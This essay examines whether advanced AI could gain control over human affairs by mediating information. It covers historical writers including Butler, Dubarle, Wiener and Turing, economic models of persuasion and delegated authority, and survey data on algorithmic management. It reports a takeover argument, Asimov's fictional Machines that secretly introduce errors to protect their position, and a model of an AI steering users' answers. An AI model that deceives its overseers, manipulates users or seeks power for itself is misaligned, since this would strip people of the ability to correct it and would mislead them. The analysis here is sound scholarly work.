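# Could advanced AI control human affairs through information? The argument, the evidence and the dispute over who holds power

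## What does it mean to say that machines could control human affairs through information?

The idea that machines could control human affairs through information dates from the first years of the electronic computer, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it. Its proponents, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argue that people act on what they know or believe, so whoever controls their information can influence what they do. Computers already organize much of that information, at work and at leisure. A sufficiently advanced AI could therefore come to control human affairs without an army or a coup, by determining what people see, hear and can choose from.

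Others think that people, firms and states still hold the power, and that machines carry out purposes somebody chose. On this view, if a shop's software lists the more expensive kettle first, it does so because the shop wants to sell that kettle, and anyone who objects should complain to the shop.

The argument for machine control has four steps, each open to a different sort of test:

1. Information gives power. Someone who decides what other people know can change what they do, and can go on doing so. This is mostly a matter for theory, since economists and political thinkers have worked out conditions under which it holds and others under which it fails.
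2. Machines already stand between people and information, by selecting, ordering, summarising or writing what people see (mediation, for short). Records can show how far this is true of work, entertainment, prices and finance.
3. Mediation changes what people believe, choose and decide. It need not, because people also pick the sources that suit them, and it takes experiments to separate the effect of a news feed from the tastes of those who read it.
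4. An advanced system could hold the resulting power for itself, and not on behalf of the people who built it or pay for it. The case for this rests on arguments about how it might come about, and on how present systems behave in tests and in use.

Most of the dispute is over whether a machine could hold the power for itself. A sceptic can accept that information is power, that software mediates most information, and that this influences what people think and buy, and still conclude that all the power belongs to the software's owners. But those earlier claims are important too, because if mediation influences people only a little, it matters much less who or what does the mediating.

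### Influence, power and control

Influence means changing what someone believes or does. Power is the ability to influence people reliably, even against their wishes or interests. Control is power over outcomes when the people subject to that power cannot in practice take it back.

At first, a navigation app influences a driver by suggesting a route, and the driver goes through the town instead of along the river. This influence isn't sinister, since a passenger who remembers roads well has as much.

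Suppose most drivers in the town use the app and follow it without much thought. The company that runs it can fill a quiet street with cars or empty it, whatever the residents want. It can also send drivers past a partner's petrol stations, adding two minutes to each trip, and few of them will notice. This gives the company power, but any driver can stop using the app, and the company loses that power if enough of them do.

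Suppose finally that the road signs have come down, hardly anyone can read a paper map, and delivery firms and ambulance crews rely on the application to plan everything. It would then be fair to speak of "control", because a driver who disliked the routes would have no other way to travel, and the government couldn't shut the service down without stranding its own ambulances, even if it kept the legal right to do so. Economists would say that the government had formal authority but not real authority.

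None of this settles who has control, because a machine can be indispensable for decades and still not be in charge. If engineers at the map company choose what the routes are for, and can change that whenever they like, they have control and the software is their instrument. The software itself would have control only if it brought about outcomes that nobody at the company chose and the company could not, in practice, stop it. The company would then be in the same position as the drivers.

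### The systems, and the economy they work in

Three kinds of software come up repeatedly in the dispute. A ranking system determines which items a person sees and in what order, as in a social media feed, search page or online shop. A language model, the kind of AI system that chatbots run on, is trained on large amounts of text and can interpret and produce language. An AI agent works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as sending messages or using other software, with little step-by-step instruction.

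Someone whose boiler has failed might use any of three kinds of system to find a plumber. A ranking system puts some plumbers at the top of the list and others on the fourth page, but the householder can scroll down. A language model reads the reviews and writes a paragraph recommending one plumber. The householder can ask for reasons, though the same system will supply them. An AI agent writes to several plumbers, compares their prices, books one and pays the deposit, and the householder may not learn of the decision until the plumber arrives. These systems differ greatly in how much people hand over to them, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others without argument.

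All three deal in information, so their reach depends on how much of economic life consists of information. An information economy is one in which much of the work and value lies in producing, handling and selling information. Marc Porat (1977), in *The Information Economy*, a report for the US Department of Commerce, defined and measured it by counting firms that sell information as their product, such as publishers and broadcasters, and adding the information work that other organisations do for themselves, such as a steel mill's bookkeeping. By this measure, the information economy made up about 46 per cent of US gross national product in 1967. Apte and Nath (2007), in *Size, structure and growth of the US information economy*, put the share at about 56 per cent in 1992 and 63 per cent in 1997.

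These shares depend on what counts as information work, and they measure activity rather than power. A teacher's salary adds to the total just as a broadcaster's does. In 1967, very little of this work passed through a computer; clerks did it on paper and by telephone. A large information economy is therefore not evidence that machines run anything, but it does mean that software had a great deal of work to take over once it could handle information cheaply.

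### The history of the claim

The fear that machines might rule is older than the idea that they might do it through information. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from Samuel Butler, an English writer then living there, who signed himself "Cellarius". Butler wrote that evolution had produced a new kingdom of machines, after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms. He argued that people were building their own successors and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

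Butler's letter is a satire about machines such as steam engines and watches, which have no plans and handle no information, but it does describe a way for machines to win without fighting. They depend on people to build, fuel and repair them, and people go on doing so because each improvement serves a human interest. More and more men spend their lives tending machinery. Butler wrote that the machines would treat people kindly, as farmers treat useful animals, and that people would probably be better off under their rule. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, it only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". He was jokingly applying the test of control given above, which is whether people can still take it back.

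Information entered the debate in October 1948, when Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Cybernetics*, which founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first responses in the general press and points out that almost no real computers existed anywhere at the time, and none in France.

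*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to modern technology, reprints the article in full. Its reasoning is more careful than its headline, "Towards the machine for governing". Dubarle observed that the new machines gather and process information as well as calculate, and that their output may be a decision as well as a piece of knowledge. Some human affairs, such as the economy and public opinion, show statistical regularities. He asked whether a machine might combine facts about production and markets with what is known of average human psychology, and work out what will probably happen next. Dubarle thought two existing or planned devices made this plausible. Anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot would be a moment later, even though the pilot knew he was being shot at. A chess machine, which engineers could by then imagine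 building, would show that a machine can also pick the most favourable move.

In his 1948 newspaper article, Dubarle then borrowed from John von Neumann, the mathematician who had developed the theory of games. If governing is a game with many players, a state with such a machine becomes the cleverest player in every part of the game and the only one that co-ordinates all the parts. Everyone else must choose between near-immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan. The state would gain this control through information, merely by playing the game, with no violence from outside it.

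Wiener later printed a long translation of Dubarle's review. Dubarle had written that the machine would make the state *le meneur le plus avisé*, roughly the shrewdest leader of the play. The translation changes this to "the best-informed player", which emphasizes information more than Dubarle did.

Dubarle also raised what may be the best objection to his own machine. In human affairs the rules of the game change during play, partly because the players react to each result. As an example he gave the Gallup poll, which had just failed to foresee President Truman's re-election. Prediction might therefore be too unstable to govern by. He saw only two conditions that would stabilize it. Either most players must be unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, perhaps with some apparatus for keeping them unaware, or they must have enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few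 privileged players. The first condition would now be called manipulation and the second delegation, which means handing a decision or its preparation to someone or something else. Writers still expect control to pass to machines mainly by these two routes, though the skilled players in Dubarle's version are human.

In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener denied that the governing machine was frightening "because of any danger that it may achieve autonomous control over humanity". He thought it was too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's purposeful independence. The real danger, he argued, was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that politicians would govern by methods so mechanical that they needed no machine. He thought the second was already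 happening on both sides of the Cold War, where planners applied game theory to military policy and propaganda.

Others at the time were more willing to imagine the machine itself in charge. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, gave two talks in 1951 on machines that think. In a BBC broadcast that May, he supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, and called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still dispute how far he was joking. His argument rested on an assumption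 he had asked his listeners to grant, and he did not explain how greater intelligence would lead to control.

Isaac Asimov had filled that gap with fiction a year earlier. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950), four great Machines manage the world's economy under an elected human co-ordinator. Small errors in their results harm members of a movement opposed to the Machines. A robot psychologist works out that the Machines are making the errors on purpose, to protect their position for humanity's own good, and are hiding this to avoid resistance. They use no force, and the co-ordinator is still in office at the end. The story isn't evidence about real machines, but it helps readers picture a government that stays in office after losing control.

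Wiener left open the possibility that machines could one day control human affairs in this way. He wrote that the weakness that "saves us so far" is that the machine "cannot yet take into account the vast range of probability" in human life. The words "so far" and "yet" show that he was judging the machines of the 1950s, and that this judgement could change as machines improved. The protection also depends on differences between people. Wiener thought that machines could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another, so anything that made people more alike or easier to predict would weaken the protection too.

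A few pages later, he compares a machine that learns to the genie in the bottle. He warns that such a machine will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made", and that people who leave their choices to it without examining how it works are still responsible for what follows. This worry is about the machine itself, regardless of who owns it.

His other reason does not depend on the state of technology. He argued that armies, bureaus and corporations can themselves be machines when they use people as cogs rather than as responsible human beings, and that entrusting decisions to them is as dangerous as entrusting decisions to a machine made of metal. This complicates both the sceptics' answer and the alarmists', because even if a firm or ministry owns the software, the people inside it may not be free to decide otherwise.

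## Why would control of information give anyone power?

Long before computers, officials had a reputation for ruling through what they knew. Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote the classic account of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century, pointed out that officials own neither their offices nor the equipment in them and are supposed to carry out other people's orders. But they control a great deal because they know the files and the rules, and the minister above them usually doesn't. The minister can overrule any of them, but must first know enough to see a reason to. Officials also protect this advantage. Martin (1998), in *Power tends to corrupt*, argues that top bureaucrats control information as part of their control over subordinates and clients, which is why public access to government documents threatens them.

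Weber's officials influence decisions that somebody is visibly making. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that this is only the most obvious kind of power. Some people can keep a question off the agenda, so that nobody decides it, and some can shape what others want, so that nobody thinks of raising it. In a town whose only newspaper belongs to the owner of the local factory, the council may never discuss the factory's smoke if the paper never mentions it. The residents may not even want a discussion if the paper has taught two generations of readers that smoke means jobs. Power over wants is hard to detect, though, because a manipulated resident and a contented one behave alike, and anyone who claims to tell them apart must claim to know what they really want.

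Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, argued that power and knowledge produce each other. Institutions that supervise people collect knowledge about them, and this knowledge makes closer supervision possible. One of his examples was the quarantine of French towns during the plague in the seventeenth century, which depended on detailed records of the inhabitants. A social media feed gives its owner an advantage in two ways, because it selects what people see and records what they do next.

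Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. If a minister gets four hundred pages a day and can read forty, the private secretary who picks the forty has some power over what the minister thinks about, even if every page is true and the other 360 remain available. Ranking systems make the same kind of selection for anyone who faces more posts, products or search results than they can look at.

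*The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper by Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), applies this sort of thinking to AI. It takes its definition of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B if A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Shevlane and Dafoe argue mainly that exercising power takes work. For instance, somebody has to watch whether B obeys, or write the message that will persuade B. They describe four common ways for A to change what B does: restricting B's options, using rewards or punishments, giving instructions, and persuading. Each requires someone to collect data about B, process it to decide what to do, and then do it.

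Computers have done some of this processing for decades, but mostly where the facts were easy to put into numbers. A speed camera can detect a speeding car, but until recently only a person could judge whether an employee had been polite to a customer, or whether someone in a riot was taking part or just trying to reach the shops. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI extends the processing to such judgements. They pick out four abilities that help with every way of exercising power: using many kinds of data, such as images and speech; identifying individuals; evaluating their behaviour; and predicting how they will respond. They therefore class AI, along with writing, cameras and locks, as a "general-purpose power technology".

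The telegraph shows how a technology can change who has power without changing anyone's rank. Before the telegraph, governments had to give diplomats abroad a lot of freedom, because no instructions could cover everything that might happen in a negotiation. Once the cables were working, ministers at home could follow the talks and intervene. A US admiral complained that an officer on the Asiatic Station had once been somebody, but the cable turned him into "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". The government had always had the right to command him, but the cable made that right much easier to use.

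The telegraph gave more power to people who were already in charge. Shevlane and Dafoe stress that skill at handling information is not enough for power, which also requires what they call background resources, such as money, reputation or legal authority. A speed camera, for example, would be harmless if the local authority had no right to issue fines. This supports the sceptics, since a machine with the skills but none of the resources would still have to get them from somebody.

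None of these writers says how much power information gives, or when it gives none. Two models from economics are more exact, and the arithmetic in both can be done by hand.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can change what a listener does, and get much of what he wants, merely by choosing what information she gets. This works even if she knows exactly what he is up to and is perfectly rational, revising her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Dubarle had thought that a governing machine would need players who were either unaware of what was going on or willing to leave the decisions to others, but this listener understands the situation and makes her own decision.

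In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants only to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. He must then report the result honestly, whatever it is.

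Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all, because each has a 30 per cent chance of being guilty and she needs at least 50 per cent to convict. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, which reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and "innocent" for the other 40.

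The judge knows all this. When she hears "guilty", she reasons that 60 of every 100 defendants get this report and 30 of those 60 are guilty, so the chance of guilt is 50 per cent, and she convicts. (If the prosecutor doubted that she would convict on an even chance, he could aim for 51 per cent and lose very few convictions.) When she hears "innocent", she is certain that the defendant is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

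The prosecutor does this by giving 30 innocent people the same report as 30 guilty ones, and by never giving a guilty defendant a report of "innocent". Reports of "innocent" lose him no convictions, because the judge would have acquitted those people anyway, and the more conclusive these reports are, the more believable a report of "guilty" becomes. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who gains credibility with other customers by telling some that a car is not for them.

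He cannot go further, because a rational listener's beliefs must average out to her prior, the belief she started with. If the judge expected the report to leave her, on average, 40 per cent sure of guilt, she ought to be 40 per cent sure already. Here she ends up 50 per cent sure in 60 of every 100 cases and at zero in the other 40, and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. She convicts only when she is at least 50 per cent sure, and her average has to stay at 30, so no investigation can make her convict more than 30/50 of the defendants, or 60 per cent. In general, the maximum share is the prior divided by the belief the listener needs before she will act, provided the prior is smaller. A judge who insisted on being 90 per cent sure would convict at most one defendant in three. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no limit beyond this averaging rule, because for any spread of beliefs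 that averages to the prior, some investigation will produce it.

So the prosecutor cannot shift the judge's beliefs in his favour on average. He can only arrange for them to fall just above the point at which she convicts in as many cases as possible. This helps him because her choice is all or nothing. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobby group funds a study to influence a politician who sets policy on a continuous scale, always at her best estimate of what is right. With no threshold to aim for, the group does best to fund either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how much its preferred policy varies with the facts. Many of the decisions that software influences, such as whether to buy the kettle, are closer to the judge's all-or-nothing choice.

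The judge is no worse off. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the report, she is right about all 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions, which is also 70. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, and 30 innocent people are convicted.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) model the sender as an AI system and the listener as a human user. The system knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and its objective is to get the user to answer "yes" as often as possible, whereas the user wants to be right. If the answers are unrelated, the user scores no better with the system's advice than with her prior alone. If the answers are related, she may learn something, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that advice designed to maximize "yes" answers can close at most half the gap between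 her unaided score and a perfect one.

### What the prosecutor has to know

The model gives the prosecutor an advantage that real persuaders may lack. He can commit himself, because he chooses the investigation first and cannot bury or alter the result. The law sometimes forces such a commitment on people. US prosecutors, for example, must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who cannot commit never does better than one who can, so 60 per cent is also a ceiling for other forms of communication with this judge. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, suggest that a company makes a similar commitment when it releases a fixed version of a language model, because it settles how the model will answer before any user asks a question.

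The example also assumes that the prosecutor knows what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption. If the judge thinks that 25 per cent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor has designed his investigation for a judge who thinks 30 per cent are, a report of "guilty" raises her belief to only about 44 per cent, which is too low for her to convict. She acquits everyone, and he would have done better to look for the truth. He runs a similar risk if she can make her own enquiries, because his report only just persuades her to convict and a little extra evidence could change her mind.

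He can guard against both by aiming higher than 50 per cent, but each extra point means fewer convictions. The better he can predict the judge, the less margin he needs. Foucault's kind of knowledge therefore helps a sender persuade, because detailed records of how someone has responded in the past let him aim closer to the point at which she will act.

### When senders compete

The prosecutor's power also depends on his being the only source of evidence. A defence lawyer who can order any test she likes will spoil his plan. Once his report has made the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt, the judge is about to convict, so the defence has nothing to lose from another test, and any test that might point to innocence will save some defendants. If the judge were only 40 per cent sure, the prosecutor would have the same reason to order another test. One side always wants more evidence until the judge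 knows the truth, and the conviction rate falls to 30 per cent.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that greater competition tends to bring out more information. Their result assumes that each sender can choose any test, including one that examines exactly what a rival has left vague. Under other assumptions, economists have found that competition can reduce disclosure. The effect also depends on what the competitors want. A second prosecutor would not help the defendants, because he would be satisfied with the first one's report.

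According to Collina and colleagues, competition between advisers can serve a user about as well as a single adviser that fully shared her aims, if her interests are close to some weighted mixture of the advisers' interests. They imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each made or sponsored by a different drug company. Each system's objective is good treatment plus a bias towards its sponsor's drugs. The doctor shouldn't rely on any one of them, but if all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel out and the average of the systems' objectives is the same as the doctor's.

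To test whether such mixtures are easy to find, they had a language model rephrase one set of instructions 100 times, creating 100 slightly different "advisers" to judge ethical scenarios and films. The best mixture matched the target judgements much better than any single adviser did. They got similar results when they compared language models' answers to opinion polls with people's answers.

Combining advice from several sources works when their errors differ. But if every drug company prefers doctors to prescribe something rather than nothing, every mixture of their systems has the same bias, and adding another company of the same kind will not remove it. The same would apply to AI companies that all earn more when people spend longer with their products.

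Competition among advisers can help people even when they consult only one, as most do. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), senders first commit to what they will reveal, and the listener then chooses which one to deal with. The listener gets the whole benefit of the information as long as the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals compete for a customer by revealing the quality of what they offer. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

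*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) concludes that personalised advice helps users in a competitive market, even though nobody else can see what a system tells each of them. A rival can win over each user separately by telling her more. This pressure is absent when there is only one sender.

The listener can also protect herself by committing in advance to how she will respond. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge could announce that she will acquit unless the evidence leaves no doubt, and the prosecutor's best investigation would then be a perfectly accurate one. But she has to keep to this rule even when it means acquitting people she thinks are probably guilty. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) extends the idea to several senders, none of whom knows the whole truth, and finds that a listener who commits to a suitable rule can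 give them an incentive to be truthful.

There is some evidence that people behave this way. Wu and Ye tested the theory in a laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion*. A single sender used a deliberately noisy signal and the listener followed the sender's suggestions, as Kamenica and Gentzkow had predicted. When two senders competed, revealing their information publicly and in turn, they revealed more between them than the single sender did. However, unlike most users of a feed or a chatbot, players in an experiment like this know the rules of the game.

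### The boss and the adviser

The judge at least makes up her own mind about each case, but someone in charge can end up merely approving what another person has chosen. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this happens. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have rights over a company's directors, but the top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Like Weber, they attribute the difference to who has the information.

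In their model, a boss and an adviser must choose one of several projects, some bad enough that neither would choose blindly. With probability E, the boss finds out what each project is worth and picks her favourite. With probability e, the adviser finds out. If he knows and she doesn't, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because she would probably do worse by overruling him. If neither knows, they do nothing. The adviser therefore gets his way when he is informed and she is not, and the probability of this, (1 − E)e, is his real authority.

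Suppose the boss and the adviser favour the same project with probability a, and the boss gains 1 from her favourite project and nothing from the adviser's if it is a different one. Her expected gain is E + (1 − E)ae. Checking takes time, so suppose it reduces this gain by E²/2, which is small for a little checking and much larger for near-certainty. A small increase in E adds 1 − ae per unit to her expected gain, because she would have got ae anyway by relying on the adviser, but the time spent checking subtracts E per unit. She stops where the two are equal, at E = 1 − ae.

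The next table shows what happens as the adviser becomes better informed if the two agree 90 per cent of the time (a = 0.9). The numbers illustrate how the model works and do not measure any real organisation.

| | Adviser informed half the time (e = 0.5) | Adviser informed 95% of the time (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the boss informs herself (E) | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Adviser's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.225 | 0.81 |
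| How often the adviser gets his way and the boss would have preferred something else | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Boss's gain after the cost of checking | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The adviser knows almost twice as much as before, but his real authority is more than three and a half times as great, because the boss has largely stopped checking. Nobody has tricked her. She is better off than she was, and by her own standards she is right to check less. She has the same formal authority as before and could still reject a recommendation. But about 8 decisions in 100, up from 2, now go the adviser's way when she would have wanted something else, and she can't tell which ones.

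Skill alone would not have done this. If the better adviser shared the boss's interests only one time in five, she would inform herself 81 per cent of the time, and his real authority would be about 0.18. She gives up more of her decisions the more she trusts him, though not out of the goodwill Dubarle had in mind.

Scarce attention, which Simon described, makes it harder for a boss to check what her subordinates tell her. Aghion and Tirole find that overwork and urgent deadlines both increase a subordinate's real authority. If checking becomes twice as hard for the boss, perhaps because she has taken on a second department, she does half as much of it. The weaker adviser's real authority then rises from 0.225 to 0.36, although he has learned nothing new.

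The worked example holds the adviser's knowledge fixed. In the full model, the more the boss checks, the more often she will overrule him, and the less effort he puts into gathering information. A boss may therefore choose to stay partly ignorant to keep her staff motivated. This would matter less with software, because checking its output doesn't make it gather less information.

Aghion and Tirole also ask whether an adviser will tell his boss something that makes it easier for her to check on him. If he tells her, she will be informed more often and choose her own favourite. Assuming agreement works the same both ways, her choice gives him on average a share a of what he would get from his own favourite. If he keeps quiet, he will get his own favourite more often, provided he is informed, which has probability e. He gains by telling her only if a is greater than e. With a at 0.9, an adviser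 who is informed half the time gains by helping her, but one who is informed 95 per cent of the time does not. Both advisers' interests agree with hers equally often, but the one who is informed more often has more to lose when she looks into the matter herself.

This result applies only if the adviser has interests of its own or serves somebody else's. The mathematics is the same whether the adviser is a person, a firm or a machine, so it can't show which of them would hold the power. Real authority also isn't control as long as the boss can take the decision back by doing the work of checking. If nobody in her office remembered how to check, she would lose that option, much like the drivers who could no longer read a map.

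### Forgetful bosses and trusting judges

Both models are about people who think clearly and know whom they are dealing with. If the judge wrongly believed that the prosecutor's reports were always accurate, and nothing forced him to be honest, he could report "guilty" for all 100 defendants and she would convict every one. The 60 per cent ceiling holds only if the listener knows how the evidence was produced. Few people who scroll through a feed know what its ranking system favours, and they may have no way to find out.

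The boss is harmed in a similar way if she misjudges the adviser's aims. Suppose she thinks he shares her interests 90 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50. She will check as rarely as if she were right, so he will get his way against her wishes in about 41 decisions out of 100, not the 8 she expects.

Real people may be easier or harder to control than rational ones. They misjudge probabilities and come to believe things they hear often, which should help a manipulator. But they also ignore good evidence, and some will do the opposite of what an expert recommends because the expert annoyed them. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be part of the reason, since the rational judge in their model never does worse than she would with no information. Experiments can test how large such effects are and whether people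 rely too much on advice from machines. Both models also assume that one party can learn everything relevant to the decision, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no central authority could do for a whole economy.

The models also leave out habit. The boss in the models decides each time how much checking is worthwhile, but a real person who has approved five hundred recommendations in a row may have stopped considering whether to check. Habit can also hinder a persuader, because a new feed will have trouble reaching someone who has read the same newspaper for forty years and looks at nothing else.

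Kamenica and Gentzkow deliberately leave force out of their model. They divide the ways of getting people to do things into persuasion and incentives, count coercion as an incentive, and study only persuasion. Yet their courtroom example depends on force. The prosecutor needs to persuade only the judge, because police officers will take convicted defendants to prison whether or not they agree to go. His information is valuable to him because the judge already has power over other people. Anyone who could supply the judge's evidence in his place, human or machine, would get the use of those officers without having to command them.

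## How far do computers already organise work?

Much of a manager's job is handling information. She has to know what work there is, who is free to do it and how fast it is going, and her instructions are information too. Algorithmic management means using software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. It has gone furthest in companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which organise drivers and couriers through an app.

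### An evening on a delivery app

A courier who delivers restaurant meals by bicycle would have much the same evening at most delivery companies, though the details differ.

A courier opens her delivery app at seven in the evening and waits. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026), app workers described spending 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders, without pay. When a customer orders a curry, software estimates which nearby courier could deliver it soonest and sends her an offer with a fee. She has a short time to accept, and she can't see how the software set the fee or whether it offered another courier more.

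She is free to refuse, at least on paper. But Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they considered unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. (Both work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stricter rules on these companies.)

Once she accepts, the app shows a route and an expected time, and her phone reports her position. She is paid per delivery, so nobody has to tell her to hurry. The customer then rates her, and the app adds the rating to its record of her refusals and late arrivals. On some apps this record affects which shifts she can book. The software may suspend her account if the record looks like fraud or her ratings fall too low, and she then earns nothing until somebody restores the account. Simet and Bacciarelli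 cite a survey of app workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

Managers and engineers chose the formula for her fee long before the evening. A support worker may answer her messages during it, and another may read her appeal if she loses her account. But nobody approves the individual orders, and a person could hardly do so in time to deliver the food hot. Waiting a day for someone to look at the evidence before a suspension, however, would usually cost the company little, and courts and legislators have concentrated on this point.

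A warehouse worker is more likely to have a human supervisor nearby, but her scanner tells her which item to fetch next and records the time between scans. Lecher (2019), in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, published documents from a labour dispute in Baltimore in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that its system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The company had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. That would put them in the position of Aghion and Tirole's boss, who can always reject a recommendation but must first find out enough to see a reason to reject it.

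### How many people work like this?

Survey estimates range from one in ten to nine in ten, mostly because the surveys count different things. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from its Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC). New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that 90 per cent of firms in the United States and 79 per cent in the European countries use algorithmic management tools.

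These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. The OECD counted fifteen uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, including drawing up work schedules, tracking location, analysing the tone of calls or emails, keeping a leaderboard and punishing poor performance. A bakery that uses software to draw up its weekly rota therefore counts as having algorithmic management, and so does a call centre that uses it to score every conversation. The difference matters for a claim about power. The kinds of tools in use also vary by country, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* found evaluation tools "highly prevalent only in the United States".

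Workers report much less management by computer than managers do. In a 2024 survey across the European Union, described in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 17 per cent of workers said that, to a large or some extent, a computer program monitored their performance, 16 per cent said one allocated their tasks, and 10 per cent said one determined when they worked. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, concluded that these practices are "not that widespread". They were most common in fields such as financial services.

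Both results can be true. If a firm uses software to direct fifty van drivers but not its other two thousand employees, the OECD counts the firm as a user, while most of its workers would tell Eurofound that no program manages them. Some workers would also answer wrongly, because an employee who gets her rota from a supervisor may not know that software wrote it.

The largest of these surveys, AIM-WORK, was run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and covered 70,316 people in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025. It measured the use of digital tools, the digital monitoring of work and algorithmic management separately, as JRC researchers explain in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Over 90 per cent of workers used digital devices and about a third used AI for work. The JRC found that monitoring was common, especially of working hours and of when people entered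 or left the building, and that algorithmic management was "less prevalent but also quite significant". The JRC's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, which reported an earlier survey of Germany and Spain, had put the shares at between 10 and 20 per cent.

Software records far more people than it directs. The worker surveys are the better guide to how many it manages, and for Europe they suggest that any single practice affects roughly one worker in six.

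### Pay, freedom and accidents

The best evidence on pay comes from Uber in Britain. The company used to keep a fairly steady share of each fare, but in 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", under which software varies both the fare and the driver's pay. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, compared the two periods using records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. After the change, drivers earned less per hour, spent more time waiting and found their pay harder to predict. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, and pay became more unequal between drivers.

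The drivers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a rise in the number of drivers. The finding about Uber's share is harder to attribute to such causes, because more competition for trips would not by itself change how the company divides a fare.

Uber's power over hourly earnings has a limit. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied what happened when Uber raised its fares in American cities. Drivers earned more per hour at first, but they responded by working longer, so each spent more time without a passenger. After about eight weeks, hourly earnings had returned to their previous level. Two of the three researchers had worked for Uber, which is a reason for caution, though the result doesn't especially flatter the company. As long as people can join and leave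 freely, Uber's software can set the price of every trip without determining drivers' hourly earnings.

French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde surveyed more than 1,000 delivery riders in Paris and Bordeaux. The riders worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, according to Human Rights Watch. The software is only partly responsible for this low pay. Most of the riders are self-employed, so the minimum wage does not protect them, and a human dispatcher could pay them just as badly.

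The evidence on accidents has the same weakness. A 2026 study from Dresden, which Human Rights Watch cites, put the average for delivery riders in Germany at just under one traffic accident a year, and at roughly five for those in their first year. Cycling through a city at night is dangerous whoever plans the route. To find out how much risk the app adds, someone would have to compare these riders with others who do the same work for a human dispatcher.

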